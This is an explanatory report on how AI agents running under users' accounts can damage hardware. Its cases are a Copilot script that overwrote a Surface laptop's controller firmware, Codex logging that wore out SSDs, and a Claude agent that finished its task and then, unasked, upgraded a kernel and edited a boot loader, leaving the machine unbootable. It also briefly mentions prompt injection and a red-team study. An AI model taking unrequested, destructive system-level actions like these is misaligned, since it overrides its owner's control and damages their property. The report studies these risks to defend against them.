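# How AI agents with ordinary computer accounts can damage hardware

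## How software accounts reach hardware

Software can damage the machine it runs on. Programs have worn out storage drives, overwritten firmware (software stored in a device's own memory that starts or runs the device), and changed voltage, cooling and the behaviour of attached equipment. The best-known early case is the CIH virus of 1998, and most later cases involve malware, security researchers or ordinary human mistakes. Two cases involving AI tools became public in June 2026. A script written by Microsoft's Copilot assistant disabled a Surface laptop, and OpenAI's Codex wrote so much log data that it could have used up a drive's rated life.

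Coding agents such as Codex are AI systems that write and run commands and code to complete a task. Computer-use agents operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Both commonly run under the account of the person who started them, so they can do whatever that account can do to the hardware. What they can do depends on the layers between a program and a device, the type of account, and the protections manufacturers build into the device.

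### From a program to a component

A program on a modern computer usually reaches a device by sending a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls programs' access to hardware. The kernel passes the request to a driver, the software the operating system uses to control that device. The driver sends instructions to the device, where firmware usually operates the physical component, such as a motor, a flash chip or a screen's backlight.

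Microsoft's *What is a driver?* uses a USB toaster to show how a request reaches hardware. The toaster's driver cannot communicate with the toaster directly, so it sends its request to the driver for the computer's USB controller. Only that second driver writes to the controller hardware, which then communicates with the toaster.

The processor enforces the first step of the path. Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* explains that applications run in a restricted mode, in which each has its own private memory and none can reach the memory reserved for the operating system. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, describes an early form of this restriction. In their design, the processor has one extra bit of state, which is on only while a "supervisor" program runs. A user program can turn the bit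 on only by handing control to the supervisor at a planned entry point, so it never holds the supervisor's privilege itself.

At that entry point, the kernel checks whether the account making the request is allowed to send data to the device, but it generally cannot determine whether the data will harm the device.

The operating system restricts drivers much less than ordinary programs. Microsoft notes that all kernel-mode code shares one memory space, so a driver that writes to the wrong address can corrupt the operating system or another driver, and a driver that crashes also crashes the whole machine. IEEE's *Device Drivers* describes a good deal of research into isolating drivers to prevent such failures.

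### What each account can reach

An ordinary user account can run programs and change its own files but not system settings. An administrator account, called root on Linux, can change the whole system.

Microsoft's *Understand UAC elevation prompts*, an older training page, lists which Windows tasks need an administrator. An ordinary user can change display settings, choose battery power options and connect a Bluetooth device, but installing a driver or a Windows update takes an administrator. Ordinary users cannot defragment the hard drive, "but a service does this on their behalf". Similarly, for many everyday functions, a system service does a fixed version of a job that the account has no right to do itself. With the usual settings, even a person in the administrators' group runs programs with ordinary rights until they approve a prompt.

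Linux presents most devices as files with owners and permissions. An ordinary user account can normally use the screen, sound and camera of the machine the person is sitting at, and can read many temperature sensors. The root account can also write directly to a drive, bypassing the file system, load drivers into the kernel, and change fan and processor power settings where the hardware allows it. It can also change UEFI variables, which are settings stored in the motherboard's permanent memory.

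On macOS, a standard account can change its own settings and use attached devices. An administrator can install software for all users and, after entering a password, run commands as root. Apple restricts even root's access to parts of the system.

In general, an ordinary user account can use a device, while an administrator account can change how the device works. The exact permissions vary because driver writers and device makers decide many of them.

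### Four kinds of control, and effects that need none

The kinds of control that matter for damage include cooling, power, firmware and attached devices. Many laptops come with a utility for switching between quiet and fast fan profiles. Power settings can put a laptop to sleep after ten idle minutes. Firmware is usually changed through updates. PC Perspective's *The Attack Surface On Microsoft Surface Shrinks* (2026) describes the remedy for the Surface fault as installing a new BIOS, the older name for the firmware that starts a PC. People use attached devices when they pair a headset or print a page. Sleep settings, headsets and printing normally need only an ordinary user account. Firmware updates normally need an administrator account, as do many fan utilities, at least during installation.

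These controls overlap inside the machine. Many laptops have an embedded controller, a small separate processor that has its own firmware and handles power, cooling, the keyboard or the backlight. The Surface script was supposed to adjust the backlight.

Some physical effects on hardware don't require control over a device. Every calculation turns electricity into heat, and every write to a flash drive wears the drive slightly, so a program needs only permission to compute and save files to cause both effects. Logging is an ordinary task for a program, yet Notebookcheck reported that Codex's logging wrote about 37 terabytes to one user's drive in 21 days.

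### Restart, repair, replacement

The mildest outcome is a fault that a restart clears. Restarting usually fixes a crashed driver or a frozen screen, because it empties the working memory that held the fault.

Restarting a device does not undo a bad change to its permanent memory, because the device loads the same bad contents again. If those contents include the firmware that the machine needs to start, the software has bricked the machine, meaning that it cannot start and ordinary reinstallation cannot repair it, though its parts may be undamaged. CIH did this to PCs running Windows 95 and its close relatives, which had no separate administrator account. It corrupted hard drives and the chips that held the boot firmware. The security company Kaspersky recalls that the repair meant replacing those chips and rewriting the data, with equipment that home users did not have. More recently, the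 script overwrote the firmware of the Surface laptop's embedded controller, according to PC Perspective.

The last outcome is permanent wear or destruction, such as an exhausted flash drive, an aged battery or a burnt circuit, and the only remedy is to replace the part.

Kaspersky argues that CIH did not really inflict physical damage, because the motherboards could be returned to working order. That is fair as a matter of engineering, but for an owner, whether a bricked device is repairable often depends on the price of the repair. Kaspersky notes that someone with the right equipment could restore a hard drive with altered firmware, but in practice people throw the drive away because that is cheaper.

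### Hardware cut-outs and an old saying

A hardware cut-out is a protection built into a device that slows it or switches it off regardless of software commands. A modern processor slows down when it gets too hot and powers off if that is not enough. Many battery packs contain a circuit that disconnects the cells when the current or voltage leaves its safe range. If a cut-out really is independent of software, an administrator account can't override it any more than an ordinary account can.

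People used to say that software could not damage hardware because cut-outs protected it. Kaspersky describes stories from the early days of the PC about viruses that burned out monitors or made hard drive platters resonate until they broke. Antivirus developers answered that some of this was possible in theory but that built-in protections would prevent it. They were probably right about most of the stories but wrong as a general rule, because some hardware had no such protection.

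Monitors are the clearest example. In the 1990s, Linux machines used free display software called XFree86. Its guide to video timings warned owners of fixed-frequency monitors never to exceed the rated scan rate, which is how fast the computer makes the monitor draw: "You can smoke your hardware doing this!" The guide said some newer monitors might shut themselves down at dangerous rates, "but don't rely on it". Certain older models that accepted several rates also had little protection, and overdriving them could wear the circuitry, age the screen's phosphors and increase the radiation the monitor gave off. On a typical Linux machine, the scan rate was set in a system file that only root could change. The owner of a burnt-out monitor had to repair its electronics or buy another.

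The case of the Commodore PET is more famous, but the evidence for it is weaker. This 1977 home computer with a built-in screen had no accounts, so any program could write directly to its chips. One such write made text appear faster on early models and was reputed to destroy the monitor on later ones. André's 8-bit Pages' *Killer Poke* traces the effect to two chips driving the same signal against each other, which became a problem once later models fed that signal straight into the monitor's circuitry. When hobbyists tried it on a vulnerable PET in April 2020, the lower half of the picture collapsed towards a single line. *Killer Poke* reports no confirmed case of a destroyed machine, though it does not rule out long-term harm.

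A cut-out also protects only against the danger its designer had in mind. Overheating is easy to guard against, because a sensor can measure the temperature and trip a switch. No comparable sensor can detect that the data being written to a drive is pointless, or that a chip's new firmware is for the wrong purpose. Those cases need some other check, such as a signature on the firmware, which the manufacturer must have built in.

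### How an agent comes to hold a person's account

By default, an agent has the rights of the person who starts it. Microsoft's *How User Account Control works* explains that on Windows, a program that starts another program passes on the user's access token, the record of what the account may do. Linux and macOS pass on the user's identity in much the same way. If a developer starts a coding agent from a terminal, and the agent starts a shell to run a command, the kernel handles that command as if the developer had typed it.

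Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compared coding agents with a textbook list of 116 operating-system mechanisms and found that the agents lacked 65 of them, mostly protections. They write that whatever the model outputs "runs with the full authority of the host user", and they call this ring 0, after the processor's most privileged mode. The comparison fits the inside of the agent, where nothing separates trusted text from untrusted text, but it could mislead readers about access to hardware. An agent under an ordinary user account still runs in the processor's restricted mode and cannot install a driver. It can install one if the person starts it as an administrator or approves a prompt that raises its rights.

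When Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs in the mode that asks for approval, its file tools need permission to work outside the project folder. But that boundary is only a prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, a shell command that the user approves "can still write anywhere your user account can". To restrict such commands at the operating-system level, the user has to turn on a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files, network and devices a program can use.

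Not every agent runs under a person's account. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that coding agents run in local shells, containers or cloud sandboxes. Cloud sessions heat the provider's machines and wear their drives, with little effect on the user's laptop.

Computer-use agents can also reach hardware through the desktop. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that act for a person by repeatedly calling tools, and the desktop can be one of those tools. When such an agent works in the person's own session, it clicks in programs already open under the person's account. A settings panel or printer dialog acts on those clicks.

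An agent can damage hardware without an attacker, although much of the research on agent security concerns attackers, especially prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or file and the model follows them. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* points out that fixed permissions cannot distinguish an action the developer wanted from one that malicious content triggered, and they cannot distinguish it from a plain error either. When Codex deleted some users' files in 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the model had made "an honest mistake", in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. The Surface script and the Codex logging did not involve an attacker either.

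### Least privilege

The standard safeguard against accidents of this kind is the principle of least privilege. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The first reason they gave was that this limits the damage from "an accident or error".

They paired the rule with a default of no access, so that a system permits only what meets conditions it has named. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If a mechanism that grants access has a flaw, it tends to refuse something it should have allowed, and somebody soon complains. When a mechanism instead lists what to forbid, a flaw tends to let something through, and nobody may notice in normal use.

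Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* that coding agents routinely inherit the user's access to files, credentials and the network when they are installed, and that any restrictions are added afterwards.

Part of the trouble is that nobody knows an agent's job in advance. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a browser agent told to comment on one numbered issue in a software project. It should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, and do nothing else. If the next request is to summarise the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and the system has to infer them from a sentence of ordinary English. By the same reasoning, a script for dimming a laptop's backlight should have access to the backlight and nothing else on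 the embedded controller, but account types are far too coarse to express that limit.

Windows has moved some way towards the 1975 rule. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* describes a newer feature that grants administrator rights for a single operation and then discards them. This shortens the time in which a mistake can do harm, but it does not confine the operation to one device, and a single operation can be enough to overwrite firmware.

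## The Surface laptop disabled by a Copilot script, and similar reports

Jack Darcy, a security researcher in Australia, asked Microsoft's Copilot assistant to adjust the screen backlight on a Microsoft Surface laptop. Copilot wrote and ran scripts that sent commands directly to the laptop's embedded controller and overwrote its firmware, and the laptop stopped working. Thomas Claburn reported the case in the technology news site The Register on 12 June 2026. Slashdot's summary of his article, *Microsoft Surface Flaw Allowed Unprotected Devices To Be Bricked*, quotes Darcy as saying that Copilot "autonomously created and executed four progressively aggressive Python scripts" while looking for the values that control the backlight.

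The request should have been harmless, since an ordinary user account can change a screen's brightness. Slashdot readers pointed out that Windows has a documented way for programs to do this. Copilot instead used a method that, according to Microsoft, works only from an administrator account.

The embedded controller may have been the wrong place to look for the brightness setting. *Microsoft Surface System Aggregator Module Subsystem and Drivers*, a help text for people who build their own Linux kernel, lists the controller's functions. On every model the text covers, the controller reports battery status and temperatures and sets the cooling mode. On some models it also handles the keyboard or the mechanism that detaches the screen. Screen brightness is not on the list, though the list may be incomplete. If the controller does not set brightness, Copilot was looking for a setting that was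 not there, which might explain why each script was more aggressive than the last. This is a guess, but it fits Darcy's description.

In Darcy's account, the "single packet" that some headlines said could brick a Surface was a message sent inside the laptop, from a program to the controller, not over a network. One Slashdot reader was reminded of the old network attacks that crashed Windows machines remotely.

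### Why the controller obeyed

Some requests that programs send to devices read a value, such as the charge left in a battery, and others change one. A cautious designer keeps the two kinds separate, or has the device check for authorization before it accepts a change that could stop the machine from starting. Darcy's account implies that the Surface controller accepted both kinds through the same channel, and that a program could not tell from the outside whether a given request would read or write. This is tolerable when the program's author has the full list of commands, but dangerous when a program tries commands to see what they do, because it has to run a command to find out whether the command changes anything.

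PC Perspective adds that Surface devices relied entirely on Secure Boot to stop the controller from writing where it shouldn't. Secure Boot lets only approved, signed software start the machine. It doesn't inspect the commands programs later send to a controller, but it can help indirectly by blocking unapproved kernels and drivers that would give programs access to the controller. An owner can switch Secure Boot off, and these laptops apparently had no second check.

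A computer can keep running after its firmware is overwritten, because most of the software it needs is already in working memory. The damaged copy in permanent memory often has no effect until a chip next loads it, usually at the next restart. A person can therefore see the screen still lit after a script finishes and assume that the script merely failed. After the restart, a laptop whose embedded controller has no working firmware may not start up far enough to read a recovery disk. PC Perspective reports that an affected Surface cannot complete the self-test that a PC runs when it is switched on.

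The repair can be expensive because the embedded controller is a chip on the motherboard. A workshop with the right equipment and a good copy of the firmware may be able to rewrite the chip from outside the laptop. Otherwise it has to replace the motherboard, which in a thin laptop usually also carries the processor and memory. A firmware update from Microsoft can protect a working Surface but can't repair one that won't start, because the laptop has to be running to install it.

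### Microsoft's position

Microsoft thanked Darcy and The Register for coordinating their disclosure with the company, but described the problem more narrowly than Darcy had. It traced the problem to an outdated UEFI interface (UEFI is the modern successor to the BIOS) that could send some Surface models into a "boot loop", in which the machine restarts repeatedly without reaching the operating system. Microsoft said the loop can be triggered only if the user has administrator rights and has already disabled Secure Boot. WireByte's *Microsoft Surfaces Bricking Flaw Mostly Patched After Copilot Bug Discovery* (2026), a retelling of The Register's story, reports that Microsoft considers the risk low.

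This is reasonable as an assessment of attacks. An intruder with administrator rights can already steal or erase everything on the laptop, and would rarely gain much by also disabling it. Laptops sold with Windows normally have Secure Boot switched on, and companies that manage their employees' machines tend to keep it on. Slashdot's summary therefore says managed devices are not at risk.

Nobody attacked Darcy's laptop. An intruder would need to get administrator rights and have Secure Boot disabled, but some owners already run their machines that way. The summary lists people who run Linux, turn the protections off for gaming or use custom Windows drivers. These owners may also be more likely than most to ask a coding agent to change a hardware setting, because they turned the protections off in order to tinker.

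The comparison with an erased disk doesn't carry over to accidents either. Erasing a disk and damaging hardware are both sabotage, so an attacker who can do one gains little from the other. But the losses are very different for the owner, who can restore an erased disk from a backup but not a damaged motherboard.

Microsoft's two conditions limit accidents as well as attacks. If Microsoft is right about them, an agent could not have triggered this fault from an ordinary user account or on a laptop with Secure Boot switched on. That would protect most Surface owners. But neither the conditions nor a low risk of attack shows how likely an accident is on the remaining laptops.

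Slashdot readers argued about this too. One asked who would disable both protections, apart from a handful of Linux developers and some security researchers. Another replied that the story was about how badly Copilot had handled the assignment, not about the flaw. Both had a point, though only the first was about who the flaw could affect.

### The updates

According to Slashdot's summary, Microsoft had been "quietly patching" the fault for 90 days, which would mean since about mid-March. Microsoft's *Surface Laptop 6 for Business update history* lists new embedded controller firmware released on 6 May 2026, the first since October 2024. In the release note, Microsoft wrote in general terms that the firmware "reduces potential system vulnerabilities to help protect against malicious threats". Microsoft released another version on 22 June, ten days after Claburn's article, and said that it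 addressed a possible privilege escalation, a flaw that lets a program gain rights it should not have.

Neither note mentions that a laptop might fail to start. The dates fit the reported repair but don't establish that either update was the repair. The notes also gave owners no reason to think a mistaken script was a danger, since one refers to malicious threats and the other to a program gaining rights.

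Microsoft offers both updates to machines running a recent version of Windows 11. Owners who have replaced Windows with Linux are among the people most exposed to the fault, but they would not receive the updates in the usual way. Microsoft also said it had updated "most impacted devices", so some had no update at the time of the statement.

In the longer run, Microsoft is replacing the controller firmware. David Abzarian, the chief architect for Surface, said the company is writing an open-source version from scratch in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. It's unclear how much Rust would have helped Darcy, because a controller that accepts a harmful command will carry it out whatever language its firmware is written in. The rewrite does give the designers a chance to reconsider which commands the controller accepts, and from whom.

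### What remains unclear about the Surface case

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several products, including a general chat assistant and a coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. Slashdot's summary refers only to "Microsoft Copilot", but Darcy's statement that Copilot ran the scripts itself suggests a product that can act as a coding agent. Depending on the product and its settings, Darcy may have approved four scripts in a row, or Copilot may have run them without asking for approval, so that nobody had a chance to stop it after the third.

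The operating system is also uncertain. A Slashdot reader guessed that it was Linux from the technical terms in Darcy's quotation, and the Linux kernel documentation supports the guess. It describes a "more or less" direct connection between programs and the Surface controller. The connection is meant for development and debugging and "should not be used or relied upon in any other way". Linux does not switch it on by default, so if Darcy's laptop ran Linux, someone or something had switched it on. Darcy may have done so earlier for other work, or Copilot may have done it during the search. It would be much more worrying if Copilot did it, because the agent would have opened a debugging connection to dim a screen.

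Accounts of the damage differ. Darcy says that the scripts overwrote the embedded controller's firmware. PC Perspective says that an unpatched Surface could overwrite its UEFI and Secure Boot firmware, which is separate software with a different function. Microsoft describes a boot loop and does not mention overwritten firmware. (Deleting UEFI variables has disabled other laptops, but nobody has said that this happened here.) All three could be describing one chain of events, in which a damaged controller prevents the UEFI firmware from starting the machine. Microsoft has confirmed less than Darcy claims: a fault existed and could stop a Surface from starting. Its statement leaves open whether a repair needs new parts.

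It is also uncertain which models have the fault. The Register's source thought every model except the Surface Go had it, and listed Surface Laptops 3 to 6 and Surface Books 1 to 3. Nobody had tested the versions with ARM processors. According to the Linux help text, Surface Go models lack this embedded controller, which fits the exception. The list fits less well, because it includes the first Surface Book and the help text's coverage begins with the second.

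Slashdot, PC Perspective and WireByte all retell Claburn's article, which relies on Darcy for what Copilot did. None of them reports that anyone has repeated the result. Microsoft's investigation corroborates the weakness in the laptop, which the company had strong reason to deny if it could, but it doesn't corroborate the four scripts.

### An upgrade that nobody requested

A similar incident in 2024 did less damage. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was using an agent that let Anthropic's Claude run commands and read their output. He wanted to connect to his desktop computer from his laptop but did not know the desktop's address on his network. He asked the agent to make the connection, then walked away and forgot about it.

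Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode, installs updates* reproduces Shlegeris's account of the next ten minutes. The agent found the desktop and logged in, which was all he had asked for. It then looked at the system information and began upgrading software, including the Linux kernel. When the upgrade seemed slow, the agent "got impatient", as Shlegeris put it, and investigated the delay. He had come back by the time it finally edited the settings of the boot loader, the small program that starts the operating system, but he "was amused enough to just let it continue". After the edit, the computer no longer started.

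Upgrading a kernel and changing the boot loader both require root access, so the agent must have been running as root or able to switch to it. It damaged only software on the disk, so the machine was not strictly bricked, and Shlegeris had not lost it as Darcy had lost the Surface. The usual repair for a broken boot loader is to start the computer from a USB stick and correct the settings, or at worst to reinstall the system.

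Neowin's own summary of the case is misleading. Neowin writes that Shlegeris had asked for routine administration, including some software updates, and suggests that the job went wrong because of a programming error or a misread command. But the post it quotes contains no request for updates, and by Shlegeris's account the agent finished its job and then started another one.

That also separates Shlegeris's case from Darcy's. Copilot was still working on the backlight when it disabled the Surface, so a strict instruction to stick to the task might not have prevented the damage, though it might well have protected Shlegeris's desktop. A sandbox that kept the agent away from system files and hardware could have helped in both cases, because it would not have depended on how the agent understood the request.

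Shlegeris saw what the agent was doing before it finished and could have stopped it, but he was amused and let it continue. He was an expert on the risks of AI systems and the computer was his own, so he was free to follow his curiosity. His case shows that human supervision depends on whether the supervisor wants to stop the agent.

### A BIOS repair that worked the second time

In August 2026 Doug Brown, who writes the electronics blog Downtown Doug Brown, described a case in which the AI model never touched the hardware. His motherboard, from a cheap 2008 desktop called the eMachines EL1200, officially supported 4 gigabytes of memory. He had installed 8, which worked, except that the machine froze whenever he tried to open the BIOS settings screen. He had given up on the problem in 2021. In 2026 he gave Claude Opus 5 a copy of the BIOS and asked why the machine froze.

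A little over half an hour later, Claude returned a correct explanation and a patched BIOS. To show the size of each memory module, the BIOS converted the number of megabytes into digits by repeatedly dividing by ten, using an instruction whose result could not exceed 255. A 2-gigabyte module has 2,048 megabytes, and the first division gives 204, which fits. A 4-gigabyte module has 4,096 megabytes, and the first division gives 409, so the processor raised an error and the screen froze. Claude replaced the instruction with one that allowed larger results. It also told Brown that a single 4-gigabyte module would cause the same freeze, and he confirmed this with a test.

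Brown installed the patched BIOS himself, with root access. The installation program checked what it had written and reported success. When he restarted the machine, the processor fan turned but nothing else happened.

He told Claude, which found the mistake in six minutes. The original BIOS stored the faulty section compressed. Claude had put the corrected section back uncompressed, which took up more room, and had shifted everything after it to make space. Some of the shifted parts had to stay at fixed positions, and the machine could no longer find them. The bug fix itself was correct, but a single error in the firmware needed for startup can stop a machine from starting. The check after installation could not catch the mistake because it only confirmed that the chip contained exactly what Claude had produced.

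The chip was soldered to the motherboard, and Brown's external equipment did not recognise it until he detached one of its pins. He then restored his backup of the original BIOS and reattached the pin, and the machine started. Meanwhile, Claude had produced a second version, with the section compressed and the other parts in their old positions. Brown had asked for more testing this time, so Claude wrote a small simulator to run the corrected routine and checked the compressed section against the BIOS's own decompression code. Brown installed this version, and it worked.

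The loss was some hours of work on what Brown calls "essentially a scrap computer by today's standards". He concludes that AI works best when it has a feedback loop and can try again. That is good advice for ordinary software, where a failed attempt wastes a few seconds, but a failed attempt at firmware can require a repair like this one. Few laptop owners have a backup of their firmware, the equipment to restore it and the nerve to solder on the motherboard. Brown seems to have recognized this, because he asked for the extra tests on the ground that he couldn't keep rescuing the board.

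Unlike in Darcy's case, a person stood between the model and the machine, but this did not prevent the brick. Brown could decide whether to install the BIOS, and he knew that the attempt might fail. However, he could not see the mistake by looking at the file, and he didn't claim to have tried. The damage was reversible because he had a backup.

### A controller lost in a security test

Cybersecurity Dive reported that in 2026, researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude in a simulated attack on a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer used to run pumps and factory machinery. They worked in a test environment and guided Claude through much of the job. The attack succeeded, but Claude then bricked the controller while trying to improve the attack.

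The distinction between ordinary and administrator accounts is not much use here, because the point of the exercise was to get around the controller's protections. The article doesn't mention a repair. As in the other cases, nobody intended the outcome; the researchers wanted a working controller that they could command. Daniel dos Santos, Forescout's vice president of research, stressed that the AI had needed a researcher's help. That makes responsibility for the loss harder to assign than in Shlegeris's case, where the agent worked alone for at least ten minutes.

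Only Darcy and Shlegeris had agents working unsupervised on their own computers, and only Darcy's agent reportedly damaged firmware. Brown carried out the step that caused the damage himself, using a file Claude had made. The Surface is therefore the only one of these four cases that provides evidence that an unsupervised agent can brick the computer it runs on.

### Why the reports give no rate

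How often agents disable machines is unknown, because no figures are available for how many machines they have disabled or how many times they have worked with enough access to do it.

The people in these reports are unusual in that they could all work out what had happened and had a reason to publish it. Darcy is a security researcher, Shlegeris runs an AI safety organisation, Brown has taken BIOS files apart for years, and Forescout studies attacks professionally. Someone without that background might find that their laptop won't turn on, take it to a repair shop and hear that the motherboard has failed. Even journalists who investigate can fail to establish the cause. According to PC Perspective, The Register had heard of earlier Surface failures that sounded similar, but could not confirm that this fault had caused them.

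Missing cases of this sort would make the known total too low. News coverage has the opposite effect and makes such failures seem more common than they are, because reporters cover a Microsoft assistant that disables a Microsoft laptop but not one that dims the screen correctly. Repeated coverage can also make one event look like several. At least four articles describe a bricked Surface, and all of them are about Darcy's laptop.

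The OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* is an entry on the Forescout test in a public monitor of AI incidents. According to its summary, the work led to "the accidental destruction of hardware", but the entry classifies the event as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because "no actual harm from this AI use has been reported yet". An AI system generated both the summary and the reason for the classification, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, warns readers not to take the entries as its official views. The classification is defensible if harm means harm to the public, since Forescout broke a device in its own test. But anyone counting only the monitor's incidents would miss a case in which an AI system disabled a piece of equipment.

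Deliberate experiments can avoid some of these problems, because the researchers know what they asked the agents to do. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* describes twenty AI researchers who spent two weeks interacting with agents that could run commands. Some of the researchers behaved normally, and others tried to cause trouble. Among other failures, the agents carried out destructive system-level actions. The paper presents eleven case studies, chosen as representative, which show what kinds of failure occur but not how often they occur in ordinary use. The study was not about hardware.

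The number of opportunities for such damage is just as hard to estimate. Most work by coding agents doesn't involve firmware, so dividing the known cases by all agent sessions would give a tiny and rather meaningless figure. The relevant sessions are those in which an agent has administrator rights and a reason to change a device, and an AI company would have to examine its users' sessions to find them. Cases from different years are also hard to pool because they involve different models. Shlegeris's agent used a 2024 version of Claude and Brown used Opus 5 two years later, and there is no reason to expect the two models to have the same failure rate.

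## The Codex logging fault and the wearing out of flash storage

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's Codex was writing a detailed log of its own activity to users' drives. The log used up write endurance, the amount of data that a manufacturer rates a flash drive to take before it may wear out, though by late July nobody had confirmed a drive failure. Codex needed only permission to save a file, whereas Copilot needed an administrator account to disable Darcy's laptop, if Microsoft is right about the Surface fault.

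### Why flash memory wears out

A flash drive stores data as electric charge in cells. Its firmware writes one page at a time, usually 4 to 16 kilobytes, but it can't overwrite a page without first erasing the whole block, which contains many pages. Each cycle of writing and erasing leaves a little charge trapped in the cells. As this charge builds up, the drive misreads more bits. The firmware uses check data to correct some of these errors, but a worn block eventually produces more than it can correct.

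Early chips stored one bit per cell and survived up to 100,000 cycles, according to *Flash Drive Lifespan is a Problem* (Zhang, Zuck and colleagues, 2017). Chips with two bits per cell typically survive 3,000 to 10,000 cycles, and some with three bits survive only about 1,000. Storing more bits per cell makes storage cheaper, but the drive must then distinguish finer levels of charge, so a smaller residue can cause an error.

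The firmware spreads writes evenly over the drive so that no block wears out long before the others, and it keeps some cells in reserve. By a common rule of thumb, a drive whose cells last 3,000 cycles can take three full rewrites a day for about three years. Manufacturers are more cautious, and typically rate a 1-terabyte consumer drive for about 600 terabytes of writes, or 600 full rewrites.

One reason for caution is write amplification, in which the drive physically writes more data than a program saves. Before the firmware erases a block, it must copy any pages still in use to another block. The fuller the drive, the more copying this takes.

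The operating system adds writes of its own. Apple's developer guide *Reducing disk writes* says that iOS writes 8 kilobytes of directory information whenever a program creates or deletes a file. Zhang and colleagues compared two Moto E phones with different file systems, the software that organises files on the drive. On the phone with a file system designed for flash, the storage wore out after the app had written about half as much data as on the other phone, because the file system's extra bookkeeping doubled the writes.

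Codex kept its log in SQLite, a widely used database that Apple recommends for data that changes often. In the mode Codex used, SQLite first writes each change to a journal and later copies it into the main file, so it can write the same data to the drive twice. Deleting an old entry also writes to the drive.

Vaughan (2026), in *The 640 TB Silent Killer*, estimates amplification inside a drive at 2 to 10 times and suggests that a year of Codex logging could write several petabytes (thousands of terabytes) to the cells. That figure is a guess, and comparing it with the 600-terabyte rating would be misleading because ratings count the data a computer sends to the drive and already allow for some copying inside it.

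### The reports about Codex

The first detailed report, from 10 April 2026, described sustained writes of 5 to 16 megabytes a second and included the technical evidence, according to *OpenAI Codex silently writes 640 TB a year to users' SSDs*, a blog post from June. Little happened until 14 June, when Rui Fan, a developer who helps run the open-source data project Apache Flink, filed *Codex SQLite feedback logs can write ~640 TB/year* on GitHub, where OpenAI publishes Codex's code. Fan had noticed heavy disk activity and traced most of it to Codex's log. The issue reached the front page of Hacker News on 22 June, and OpenAI merged the first fix the same day.

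Codex kept its log at the most detailed setting, which programmers normally turn on for a short time to find a bug. The log recorded raw network messages and the opening of routine system files. The standard setting for reducing such logs had no effect on Codex. Vaughan estimates that about 96% of the log was of no practical use to the people running Codex.

The fault was hard to notice because the log file stayed small. In one 15-second sample, Codex added 36,211 entries and deleted old ones to keep the total at around 680,000. At that rate, it replaced the entire log in less than five minutes. Anyone who checked the file's size or the drive's free space saw nothing unusual. The evidence was in the drive's internal counter of total data written, which few people ever check.

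Some users did run out of space. One, who posted *Disk space exhaustion when leaving Codex open* on OpenAI's forum, had written a script to shut Codex down and clear the journal because the log kept filling the disk. This was a nuisance, but it may have helped the user, since a full disk is much easier to notice than a worn one.

A past fault in Anthropic's Claude Code had the opposite effect, producing a huge log but little wear. Classmethod's *Do AI Coding CLI Tools Destroy SSDs* (2026) describes how the program logged every operation that took longer than 75 milliseconds. Once the log file was large, writing to it also took longer than that, so the program kept logging its own writes as slow operations. One user's log grew to 42 gigabytes in a week, which is less than a hundredth of one percent of a 600-terabyte rating. Fan's drive received as much data in about 35 minutes.

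### How long a drive would last

Fan's drive recorded 37 terabytes of writes in 21 days, or 1.76 terabytes a day. At that rate, it would reach a 600-terabyte write rating in about 341 days.

The headline figure of 640 terabytes a year extrapolates the same daily rate from one machine that ran Codex around the clock for three weeks. The 37 terabytes include everything the computer wrote in that time, although Fan found that the log was the main source. The second machine, described in the April report, wrote 5 to 16 megabytes a second, which would use up the same rating in about 14 months to three and a half years.

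Most people do not run a coding agent all night, and *OpenAI Codex silently writes 640 TB a year to users' SSDs* estimates about 213 terabytes a year for someone who uses Codex eight hours a day. At that rate, the drive would take nearly three years to reach its write rating. A smaller drive generally has a lower rating and would reach it sooner.

Fan estimated that the June fixes cut log writes by about 85%. If the log caused nearly all the writing, Fan's machine would now write about 0.26 terabytes a day and take a little over six years to reach the rating. The eight-hour user would write about 32 terabytes a year and take almost nineteen years, longer than most people keep a laptop.

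The manufacturer's warranty ends when a drive reaches its rating, but many drives keep working long after that. Zhang and colleagues cite tests in which consumer drives took petabytes of writes before they failed. Even so, an owner has less reason to trust a drive that has used up its rating with the only copy of anything.

This makes the total cost of the fault hard to judge. Vaughan quotes an estimate by The Register that the fault used up "low-single-digit millions of dollars of SSD endurance" between March and June. That estimate assumes every owner would eventually have used the endurance. Someone who replaces a computer after four years, with most of the drive's rated endurance unused, would not notice the loss.

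### Whether the fixes ended the problem

OpenAI released Codex version 0.142.0 on 22 June with two fixes. Codex stopped recording every network message and left out some repetitive diagnostic data. A third fix, planned for version 0.143.0, would stop it from saving second copies of events already recorded elsewhere. Rocky (2026), in *Codex Found to Have a Serious Bug*, credits the first two fixes with the 85% reduction, while Vaughan credits all three. The 85% figure is Fan's estimate from one person's use of Codex.

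Complaints continued after Fan closed the issue. Users of the Windows desktop version could still reproduce the fault after the first fixes. Two days after the issue closed, someone reported that a MacBook Air was writing about 207 megabytes a minute with Codex nearly idle, according to IT之家's *Mac用户称OpenAI Codex导致电脑卡顿，关闭应用后也无法恢复* (2026), a Chinese news report from 20 July. That comes to 0.3 terabytes a day, slightly more than Fan's machine, which was busy, should have been writing after the fixes. The log may not have been the only cause, because the same report described a cache folder that had grown to 12 gigabytes.

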